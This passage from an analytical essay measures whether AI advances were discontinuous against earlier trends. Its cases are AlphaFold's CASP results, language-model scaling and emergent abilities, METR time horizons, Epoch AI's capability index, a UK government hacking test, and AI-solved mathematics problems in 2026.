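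Since the 1990s, researchers had tried with little success to predict which positions in a protein touch by finding positions that vary together across related sequences. One difficulty was that if position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together without touching. From about 2010, new statistical methods analyzed all pairs of positions at once, which helped distinguish direct contacts from indirect ones. These methods needed at least several hundred related sequences per protein, and cheap gene sequencing was supplying more of them. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group showed that a deep network could improve the predictions further by treating the table of contacts as an image.

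The GDT columns in the table give the best team's median score, and the last column gives the share of the best team's most confident contact predictions that were right.

| Contest | GDT, hardest targets | GDT, all targets | Correct contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | about 20 | 47 | |
| 2002 | | about 60 | |
| 2014 | | | 27% |
| 2016 | about 40 | | 47% |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | 58.9 | 68.5 | 70% |
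| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | 92.4 | about 70% |

The first figure for the hardest targets is the score of a random prediction. The later GDT figures come from Bouatta and colleagues, the two early ones for all targets from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, and the contact figures from CASP. Contact prediction had stayed at 20% or slightly more for many years. In 2016, before DeepMind had entered the contest, 26 methods beat the best contact predictor of 2014.

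### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind's first entry, AlphaFold, built on this work. Most earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact. AlphaFold's network estimated a probability for each possible distance between them. For a candidate shape with distances *d*ᵢⱼ, the program then added up a penalty over all pairs,

−Σ log [*P*(*d*ᵢⱼ) / *P*₀(*d*ᵢⱼ)],

where *P* is the network's probability for that distance and *P*₀ is the probability expected without knowing the particular sequence. It combined this with a more traditional physical energy and adjusted the shape step by step to make the total as low as possible. Xu had independently moved from contacts to distances, but used only the most likely distance for each pair and discarded the other probabilities.

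AlphaFold came first on the hardest targets, ahead of Yang Zhang's group. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives their total scores relative to the field as 52.8 and 36.6. But AlphaFold made the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins, and Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational".

Other teams had improved too. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that several groups predicted contacts about equally well in 2018. The average score of the best prediction from any team for each of the hardest targets rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. That gain of 12.8 points is about a third smaller than the 18.9-point rise in the leading team's median.

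AlQuraishi described AlphaFold's advance as roughly "two CASPs in one", or 1.8 times the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016. Since contests are two years apart, that puts AlphaFold 1.6 years ahead of the trend. Zhang's group, in second place, was almost exactly on the trend. AlQuraishi warned readers not to rely heavily on a trend based on so few contests. He noted that the gain from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large as AlphaFold's but had made few headlines.

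### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind entered a largely new program in 2020. The first AlphaFold had worked from a statistical summary of the related sequences and passed its predicted distances to a separate folding step. AlphaFold 2 processed the sequences themselves, using attention, as neural translation systems do, to give more weight to the relevant sequences and positions. It revised its representation of the protein repeatedly, then predicted the atoms' positions directly, so DeepMind could train the whole system to make the final structure accurate.

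AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4 on all targets and 87 on the hardest. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi reports that it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the best rival predictions scored below 60.

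The results were so good that one assessor wondered during the contest whether the unnamed team had cheated. Lupas's group had failed for almost a decade to interpret its X-ray data on a protein from a microbe's cell membrane, so nobody could have looked up the structure. The group solved it readily using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point. The organisers rated the contest's targets harder than those of the previous few contests, so easy targets do not explain the results.

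After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi did not expect scores above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. When he was told that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed its median score was about 80. He rejected the popular comparison with AlexNet, which he considered a much smaller advance, and said AlphaFold 2 was more like reaching 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012.

### From two years to more than eighty

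Scores barely rose during the flat years, so the trend from those years alone can't usefully convert the jumps into years of progress. AlphaFold was a ten-year discontinuity if scores on the hardest targets had been rising by less than about 1.6 points a year. For AlphaFold 2, the threshold is about 2.3 points a year. Scores clearly rose more slowly than both thresholds in the decade before 2012.

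A longer baseline avoids this problem. From 1994 to 2016 the best score on the hardest targets rose from about 20 to about 40, or 0.9 points a year. The faster trend is harder to estimate because AlQuraishi gives its size only relative to AlphaFold's gain. But the best team of 2012 almost certainly did no worse than random, so scores rose by at most about 5 points a year from 2012 to 2016. The table shows the results of AI Impacts' formula for both rates and two others. Each program is compared with the best score of the previous contest. In the logarithmic columns, the error is 100 minus the score.

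| Earlier trend | Points per year | AlphaFold, raw scale | AlphaFold, log scale | AlphaFold 2, raw scale | AlphaFold 2, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest targets, 1994 to 2016 | 0.9 | 19 years | 27 years | 29 years | 86 years |
| All targets, 1994 to 2016 | 0.6 | 12 years | 17 years | 38 years | 109 years |
| Hardest targets, 2012 to 2016 | 5.0 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years | 14 years |
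| Hardest targets, 2016 to 2018 | 9.5 | | | 1.0 years | 4.1 years |

The second row assumes that the best overall score was still about 60 in 2016. All the early figures are rough, so the difference between 86 and 109 years means little, but the difference between the long and short baselines is much larger than any such error. On the raw scale, the first AlphaFold was 19 years ahead of the long trend and about two years ahead of the short one, but it was not ahead when measured only against the gain from 2014 to 2016.

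The short baseline is more convincing for the first AlphaFold. The program used the same evolutionary data as its rivals, and the wider field kept to the recent trend in 2018. Contact prediction improved by 23 percentage points from 2016 to 2018, after improving by 20 in the previous two years. Academic groups had already ended the flat period by 2016.

AlphaFold 2 is harder to judge. The trend was 5 points a year, so even a perfect score in 2020 would have been only about six years ahead of it, and the raw scale could not have shown a ten-year jump. A logarithmic scale could, and it also seems more reasonable here because finding a protein's overall fold is easier than getting all its details right. On that scale, AlphaFold 2 was 14 years ahead of trend, or about four years ahead if the trend includes the first AlphaFold. Whether it was a substantial discontinuity depends largely on whether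 DeepMind's own earlier entry counts as part of the baseline.

An estimate based on AlQuraishi's forecast falls between these two. He had expected this accuracy about ten years after the 2018 contest, and it arrived in two, so AlphaFold 2 was about eight years early. This is one person's forecast, but he had just measured the trend when he made it. He had also expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, which he considered about right for the second-best team of 2020. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms.

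In 2020, CASP found no noticeable improvement in contact prediction over 2018, although this measure had improved quickly in the two previous contests. Anyone tracking only contact prediction would have missed the largest advance in the contest's history, which came that year.

### Ten researchers against dozens of laboratories

About ten DeepMind researchers worked on the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, were working on the same problem. He contrasted this with Go, which only a handful of people had worked on. Protein structure prediction therefore fits poorly with the idea that large jumps come from neglected problems.

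He nevertheless called the field badly neglected in another sense, because drug companies had spent almost nothing on prediction methods and academic laboratories employed hardly any professional software engineers. He guessed that half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering of its network. But finding the simple ideas also took resources, because DeepMind had first tried and discarded more complicated approaches.

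AlQuraishi also blamed the academic groups' practice of keeping their methods secret until each contest was over, which meant the field shared its discoveries only once every two years. In 2018 Xu's group had better distance predictions and Zhang's had a better program for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thought that a system combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, though no one had built one. If he is right, part of the jump came from combining advances that the field already had.

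After the 2020 contest he credited DeepMind's success first to its team's talent and second to its organisation. Its researchers were experienced professionals who worked towards one goal, while university laboratories depend on students and junior researchers who soon leave and need publications of their own. Computing power mattered too. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's TPU chips for several weeks, which was a lot for a university but not surprising for this kind of problem.

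He advised small groups to avoid racing DeepMind on problems with a clear score and plenty of data, and to work instead on questions that needed new concepts more than engineering, or at least to publish between contests. He also saw a drawback to DeepMind's speed. Over ten years, several laboratories might have published different solutions, some of them useful for other problems, but few people would now work on a problem that DeepMind had solved.

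### Catching up, and what remained hard

Other teams overtook the first AlphaFold within two years. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report that even fully automatic prediction servers in the 2020 contest were about as accurate as the best entries of 2018. DeepMind had helped by explaining its method in enough detail for many groups to reproduce it.

DeepMind revealed much less at the 2020 contest, but rivals still nearly caught up within about eight months. In July 2021, Baker's laboratory published RoseTTAFold, which borrowed several ideas from DeepMind's presentation. TechCrunch reported in a headline that researchers had matched AlphaFold 2 with a faster, freely available model, but the laboratory claimed only to approach its accuracy. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code the same month, so other groups no longer had to rebuild it.

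AlphaFold 2 predicted single protein chains, but most proteins work in complexes with other molecules. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found little overall progress on complexes in 2020. At the next contest, in 2022, the success rate rose from 31% to 90%. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* attributes the rise largely to teams building a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes into their own programs. Extending the method to this related task therefore took about two years.

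Predicting the structures of single proteins was not completely solved either. AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for one large protein in the 2022 contest, but that prediction scored only 24, little better than random.

The 2022 contest also added 12 targets containing RNA, a relative of DNA that can also fold into complicated shapes. Deep learning brought no similar jump in predicting RNA structures, and the highest-ranked teams did not use it. A year earlier, Bouatta and colleagues had questioned whether AlphaFold 2's approach would transfer to RNA. AlphaFold 2 had learned from about 175,000 known protein structures and large collections of related sequences, and researchers had measured far fewer RNA structures.

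## Large language models: smooth trends and sudden benchmark scores

AlphaFold and the game programs each did one job and were tested on it. A large language model also learns one job, predicting the next piece of a text, but people then test it on hundreds of others. Models' prediction scores have improved smoothly enough to forecast, but their scores on particular tasks have often stayed near zero through several generations of models and then risen sharply.

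### Prediction loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *P* over a test text, where *P* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

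Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute used in training. These regularities are known as scaling laws. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested them with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Their curve is

loss = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048),

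where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days, units of about 10²⁰ operations. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the loss by about 10%. GPT-3 used some 3,640 of these units and landed close to the curve, about a hundredfold beyond the range of the earlier experiments.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019 and released the full model that November. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion. Its users noticed its abilities more than its loss. When they put a few examples of a new task in the prompt, it could often do the task without further training. Arithmetic improved abruptly with model size. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time and every harder kind of problem less than 10% of the time. The 175-billion-parameter version got 100% of two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit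 additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. On the fitted curve, the larger model's extra compute lowers the loss by only about 12%.

GPT-3's performance was on trend for its compute, but it may still have been ahead of the trend over time. The Penn Treebank, a collection of news text long used to compare language models, can be used for a rough check. The best single network in September 2014 had a perplexity of 78.4, and the record four years later was 46.5. The table applies AI Impacts' formula to the next two OpenAI models.

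| Model | Perplexity | Ahead of trend, raw scale | Ahead of trend, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 35.8 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 20.5 | 0.6 years | 3.0 years |

The logarithmic scale makes more sense here because it measures loss directly. Three years is about what AlexNet and the 2011 speech network achieved. But the older systems were trained on the collection's own text, roughly one million words, while GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web. Much of its lead came from data and spending, and a forecaster who knew the scaling law and OpenAI's budget could have predicted it.

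### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved steeply. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, several families of models did no better than guessing until their training compute was more than ten times that amount.

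In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that researchers often create these jumps by how they score answers. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests, came from two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, accuracy improved smoothly with model size. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

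Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. Suppose a task has ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. The rise is more abrupt for longer tasks. In the next table, the error rate on each step falls smoothly, halving every year.

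| Year | Error per step | Ten-step task completed | Hundred-step task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 94% | 53% |

Someone who tracked only the hundred-step task and extrapolated linearly from years 0 to 2 would conclude that year 3 brought about 24 years of progress at once. That is a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, and it comes entirely from the scoring rule.

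This explains how a jump can appear, but all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that is 95% correct is of little use to someone who needs it to work. Wei and colleagues had also anticipated the objection. They found that loss on the correct answers was improving even where the scores were flat, and pointed out that some multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long chain of steps, also showed jumps.

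Later work supports parts of both positions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the same tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, including MMLU, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and this pattern remained under a smoother scoring rule. Some tasks therefore seem to have a threshold, though once it has been found, its place on a smooth curve is predictable.

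It is hard to find the smooth trend in advance. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It did this by extrapolating the logarithm of the success rate, which undoes the compounding in the table above. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the shift to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. In their best cases, this worked for models with up to four times as much compute. At the rate developers have been scaling up, that gives about a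 year's warning at most.

### METR's time horizon

A measure that pools many tasks of different difficulty is less likely to jump because of one threshold. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, built one around the time that people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

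P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. From 2019 to early 2025 the longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

Progress then sped up. By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had fallen from around 210 days historically to around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and saw no very large jumps. The next table extends the comparison to September 2026. The 2025 horizons for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 are from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the two Opus figures are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Each model's lead is measured against the model in the row above.

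| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Lead if horizons double every 210 days | Lead if they double every 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 4.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | −1.0 months | −1.6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 4.2 months | 1.4 months |
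| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 6.3 months | 3.2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 5.1 months | 0.8 months |

No model in the table gained as much as a year on either trend in a single step. Five of the six steps were ahead of the older, slower trend, and together they put Astra about 20 months ahead of it, which is the pattern of a steeper trend rather than a single jump. Measured against the 2025 pace, the six steps add up to a lead of little more than six months.

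The Astra figure comes from a harder set of tasks that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports a horizon of about one working week (40 hours in the table) and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had needed longer tasks since at least January, when it noted that even its revised suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do (METR 2026).

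That shortage makes individual horizons very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so at the 210-day pace the model may have been two months behind the trend or nearly two years ahead. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that changing how the analysis treats human times moves the doubling time by less than 10%, while counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's distance from it.

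In January 2026, before Opus 4.6, Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached half the median within weeks, and Astra was near the top of the range by September. Cotra had extrapolated mainly from the long-run trend and given only a little weight to a faster one.

A ten-year jump is hard to imagine on this measure. With a doubling every 210 days, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so a model released right after Opus 4.5 would have needed a horizon of more than 400 years of full-time work.

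Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not be equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the standard chart probably exaggerates progress in those years and understates how much it sped up afterwards.

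GPT-5's results also show that the simple model of independent steps is only approximate. If a fatal mistake were equally likely in every minute of human work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Tasks of the same length evidently differ in difficulty, so a model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

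The time horizon did jump in one variant, which measures how long a task a reasoning model can manage without writing out its intermediate steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon on this measure is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. From data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was therefore roughly three years early on the central estimate, and more than a year early even at the bottom of the range. The figure is rough because the test was nearly too easy for Astra. Still, this is the clearest case among the releases of 2025 and 2026 of a model well ahead of a forecast from measured data, and it hardly shows in the ordinary time horizon.

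### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a few dozen benchmarks. It gives every model an ability *θ* and every benchmark a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, chosen so that each model's expected score is close to

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Each benchmark therefore has its own S-shaped curve, and scores near either end give little information. New, harder benchmarks can replace old ones as models approach the maximum score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

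According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. The first reasoning models also brought a small jump. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, which was more than 8 points above the older trend, or about 1.3 years of progress at the old rate. That score was outside the range Epoch AI's fit gives for a new model on the older trend.

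The date of the change is less certain than the change itself. In another analysis, Epoch AI looked for the best place to split the line and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons that October. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and letting models compute for longer before answering. Epoch AI cautions that the measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and so supply the rewards.

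The next table compares some record scores with the trend for reasoning models. The range is Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new record on that date.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend | Range | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | 142.8 to 149.0 | 1 month |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | 147.4 to 153.5 | none |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 157.2 to 164.8 | 1 month |
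| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 | less than a month |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 | 5 months |

The last two rows are the better test, because Epoch AI fitted the line before it had scores for either model. Fable 5.2 is at the edge of the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call its score notable but just one data point. They also report that Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates scores, which moved those of strong models by about a point on average, enough to put Fable 5.2 either inside the range or clearly outside it. Fable 5.2 was only about two months ahead when measured from Astra's record, as AI Impacts' formula requires. Two leads in a row aren't enough to establish another increase in slope, though they may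 be the start of one.

Fable 5.2 was also expensive to run. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, where it also ranked first. It produced almost four times as much text as the median system. Nobody has published how far Fable 5.2 would be from the trend if every model had the same budget. That adjustment made a large difference for the first AlphaGo.

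GPT-4 is the language model most likely to have been a large jump on this index. It scored 126 in March 2023, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 that June, and no model passed GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher in February 2024. But Epoch AI's trend line for the older models starts with GPT-4, so there is no earlier slope to test this against.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so there is no basis for calling one advance larger than another. Converting gains into years of progress avoids part of the problem, but the result still depends on which scale makes past progress look like a straight line. This matters greatly for a claim about ten or twenty years of progress, but much less for leads of a few months, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over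 so short a period.

A model can also be far ahead on tests but much less so at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Models designed new tests of AI for one task in METR's November update, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects have vaguer goals and messier surroundings than test tasks, so METR's measurements could still be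 right, but a smooth trend on the tests is a poor guide to when a model will become useful for a particular job.

### The UK institute's hardest network

Some tests of hacking ability are pass or fail. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, had never beaten that network.

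A setup error gave the Astra models extra access. If Sol's runs didn't have that access, the error may explain part of the change from never to always.

The same models differed much less on broader measures. On Epoch AI's index, Astra scored about 8 points more than Sol, or roughly seven months' worth of progress in two months. Willison (2026) noted that both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index on the day Astra launched, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra level with Fable 5.1. OpenAI describes Astra as a significant jump in cyber ability in particular, so the network test may have detected a real gain that is averaged out in general indices.

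AI Impacts' method can't express the jump in years of earlier progress, because Sol scored zero and a trend that has stayed at zero gives no rate to compare against. All-or-nothing scoring also doesn't show how close Sol came to succeeding. If the attack takes many steps and a single mistake ends it, a moderate drop in the error rate per step could be enough for a model to succeed often where earlier ones usually failed.

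Compounding has limits as an explanation, however. On a long chain of independent steps, raising the chance of success from 5% to 95% requires the error per step to fall by a factor of almost 60, whatever the chain's length. Small samples can make the required improvement look larger than it was. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and ten successes out of ten with a rate as low as 74%. Going from 26% to 74% requires the error per step to fall by a factor of only 4.5. Counts of how many stages each model completed, from the same starting access, would show whether Astra's improvement was closer to 4.5-fold or 60-fold.

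## Open mathematics problems solved in 2026 against the earlier rate

An attempt to prove an open mathematical conjecture either succeeds or fails, as does an attack on a simulated network. But people have been solving open mathematics problems for centuries, so there is an earlier rate of progress for comparison. In 2026, AI systems raised the rate far above that earlier level.

### The main results

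| Date in 2026 | Result | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | An internal OpenAI model |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture disproved in three dimensions | Levent Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5 |
| 1 August | New results on ten long-standing problems | An internal version of GPT-6 Astra |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Alpöge, using internal Claude models |
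| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | An internal OpenAI model |

Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture proposes a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Jacobian conjecture is about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that, for December's result, the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

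The October release was the largest. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, too few to change the overall result.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved in stages. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver of the strip. One of OpenAI's October papers then ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, the limit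 falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving the October result without also proving the full hypothesis. The full proof came about six weeks after the October paper. According to Planet Musings, Anthropic had already reported progress on the problem in August and September.

### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

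*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best count of solved problems. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and records when each one was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were solved in the six months before the analysis came out on 2 December, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

AI contributed to almost all of the solutions in 2026. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's figures for the 300 most-discussed problems, 95 of which were resolved that year. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88, and people working without AI resolved the other seven. At the same proportion, AI would have contributed to about 30 of the 32 solutions in the top 100.

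At the pace of 1992 to 2025, solving 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years. It took half a year, so AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of more than 33 years if the six months count as a single data point.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides another estimate of the earlier rate, based on when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and settled. The times fit a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of any group of notable conjectures would still be open after a century. A list of 100 problems would then lose about 0.7 a year, slightly fewer than djbinder's count allows. The next table compares several estimates of the earlier rate.

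| Problems solved | Source of the earlier pace | Problems a year | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 of the top 100 | djbinder's count, 1992 to 2025 | under 0.94 | over 33 years |
| 32 of the top 100 | AI Impacts' half-life | 0.69 | 46 years |
| 32 of the top 100 | The record year, repeated every year | 4 | 7.5 years |
| 88 of the top 300 | djbinder's extrapolation | about 3.5 | about 24 years |
| 88 of the top 300 | People working alone in 2026 | 7.6 | about 11 years |

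The second row assumes that new problems replace the solved ones. Without replacements, the jump is 55 years.

For the top 100, the jump would be less than ten years only if the earlier pace had been at least three problems a year. That is more than three times djbinder's figure, and an error that large is unlikely. The ranking could still be biased against older successes. If it counts mentions up to the present, a problem solved in 1995 had less time to be discussed as open than one solved last month, so some older successes may be missing from the list.

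The last row gives that suspicion some support. People working without AI solved seven of the top 300 problems in eleven months, about twice the pace that djbinder's extrapolation implies. At the implied pace, seven or more would be solved by chance about one time in twenty. AI may also have solved some problems before people could. The human pace without AI would then have been higher still, and the jump for the top 300 could fall below ten years. The finding for the top 100 is more secure.

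### Difficulty, age and counterexamples

A simple count would exaggerate the jump if AI systems had solved mainly the easier problems, but the share solved was nearly the same among famous and less famous problems, at 32 of the top 100 and at most 63 of the next 200. Fame is an imperfect guide to difficulty, though if AI had solved only the easy problems, the share should have been lower among those that mathematicians discuss most. The worry was reasonable until the summer. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest successes up to August had come from problems that Erdős posed, and most of the hundreds of problems on that list are little known.

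The result is similar for problems ranked by importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) used language models to compare problems in pairs and judge which mattered more. The October release included proofs for 90 of the 500. At AI Impacts' half-life, about 3.5 of 500 problems would be solved each year, so this release equals about 26 years of progress. The ranking reflects the language models' judgments, and ProofAtlas does not present it as an expert consensus.

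Another approach is to weight each problem by how long it had been open. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) adds up the ages of problems that AI had solved or claimed to solve in nineteen months and gets 26,000 years. This total is hard to use as a measure of difficulty, because if conjectures have a constant half-life, as AI Impacts found, a problem open for 150 years is as likely to be solved next year as one open for ten.

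Counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results in djbinder's top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 78 of 372, or 21%. The share matters because a single counterexample can disprove a general conjecture, and a computer can often check it quickly, so a system that was good only at finding counterexamples could solve many problems with a narrow skill. Publicity in the summer gave the impression that AI systems were doing this. Besides the unit distance and Jacobian results, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two more conjectures disproved in late July, one of them 153 years old.

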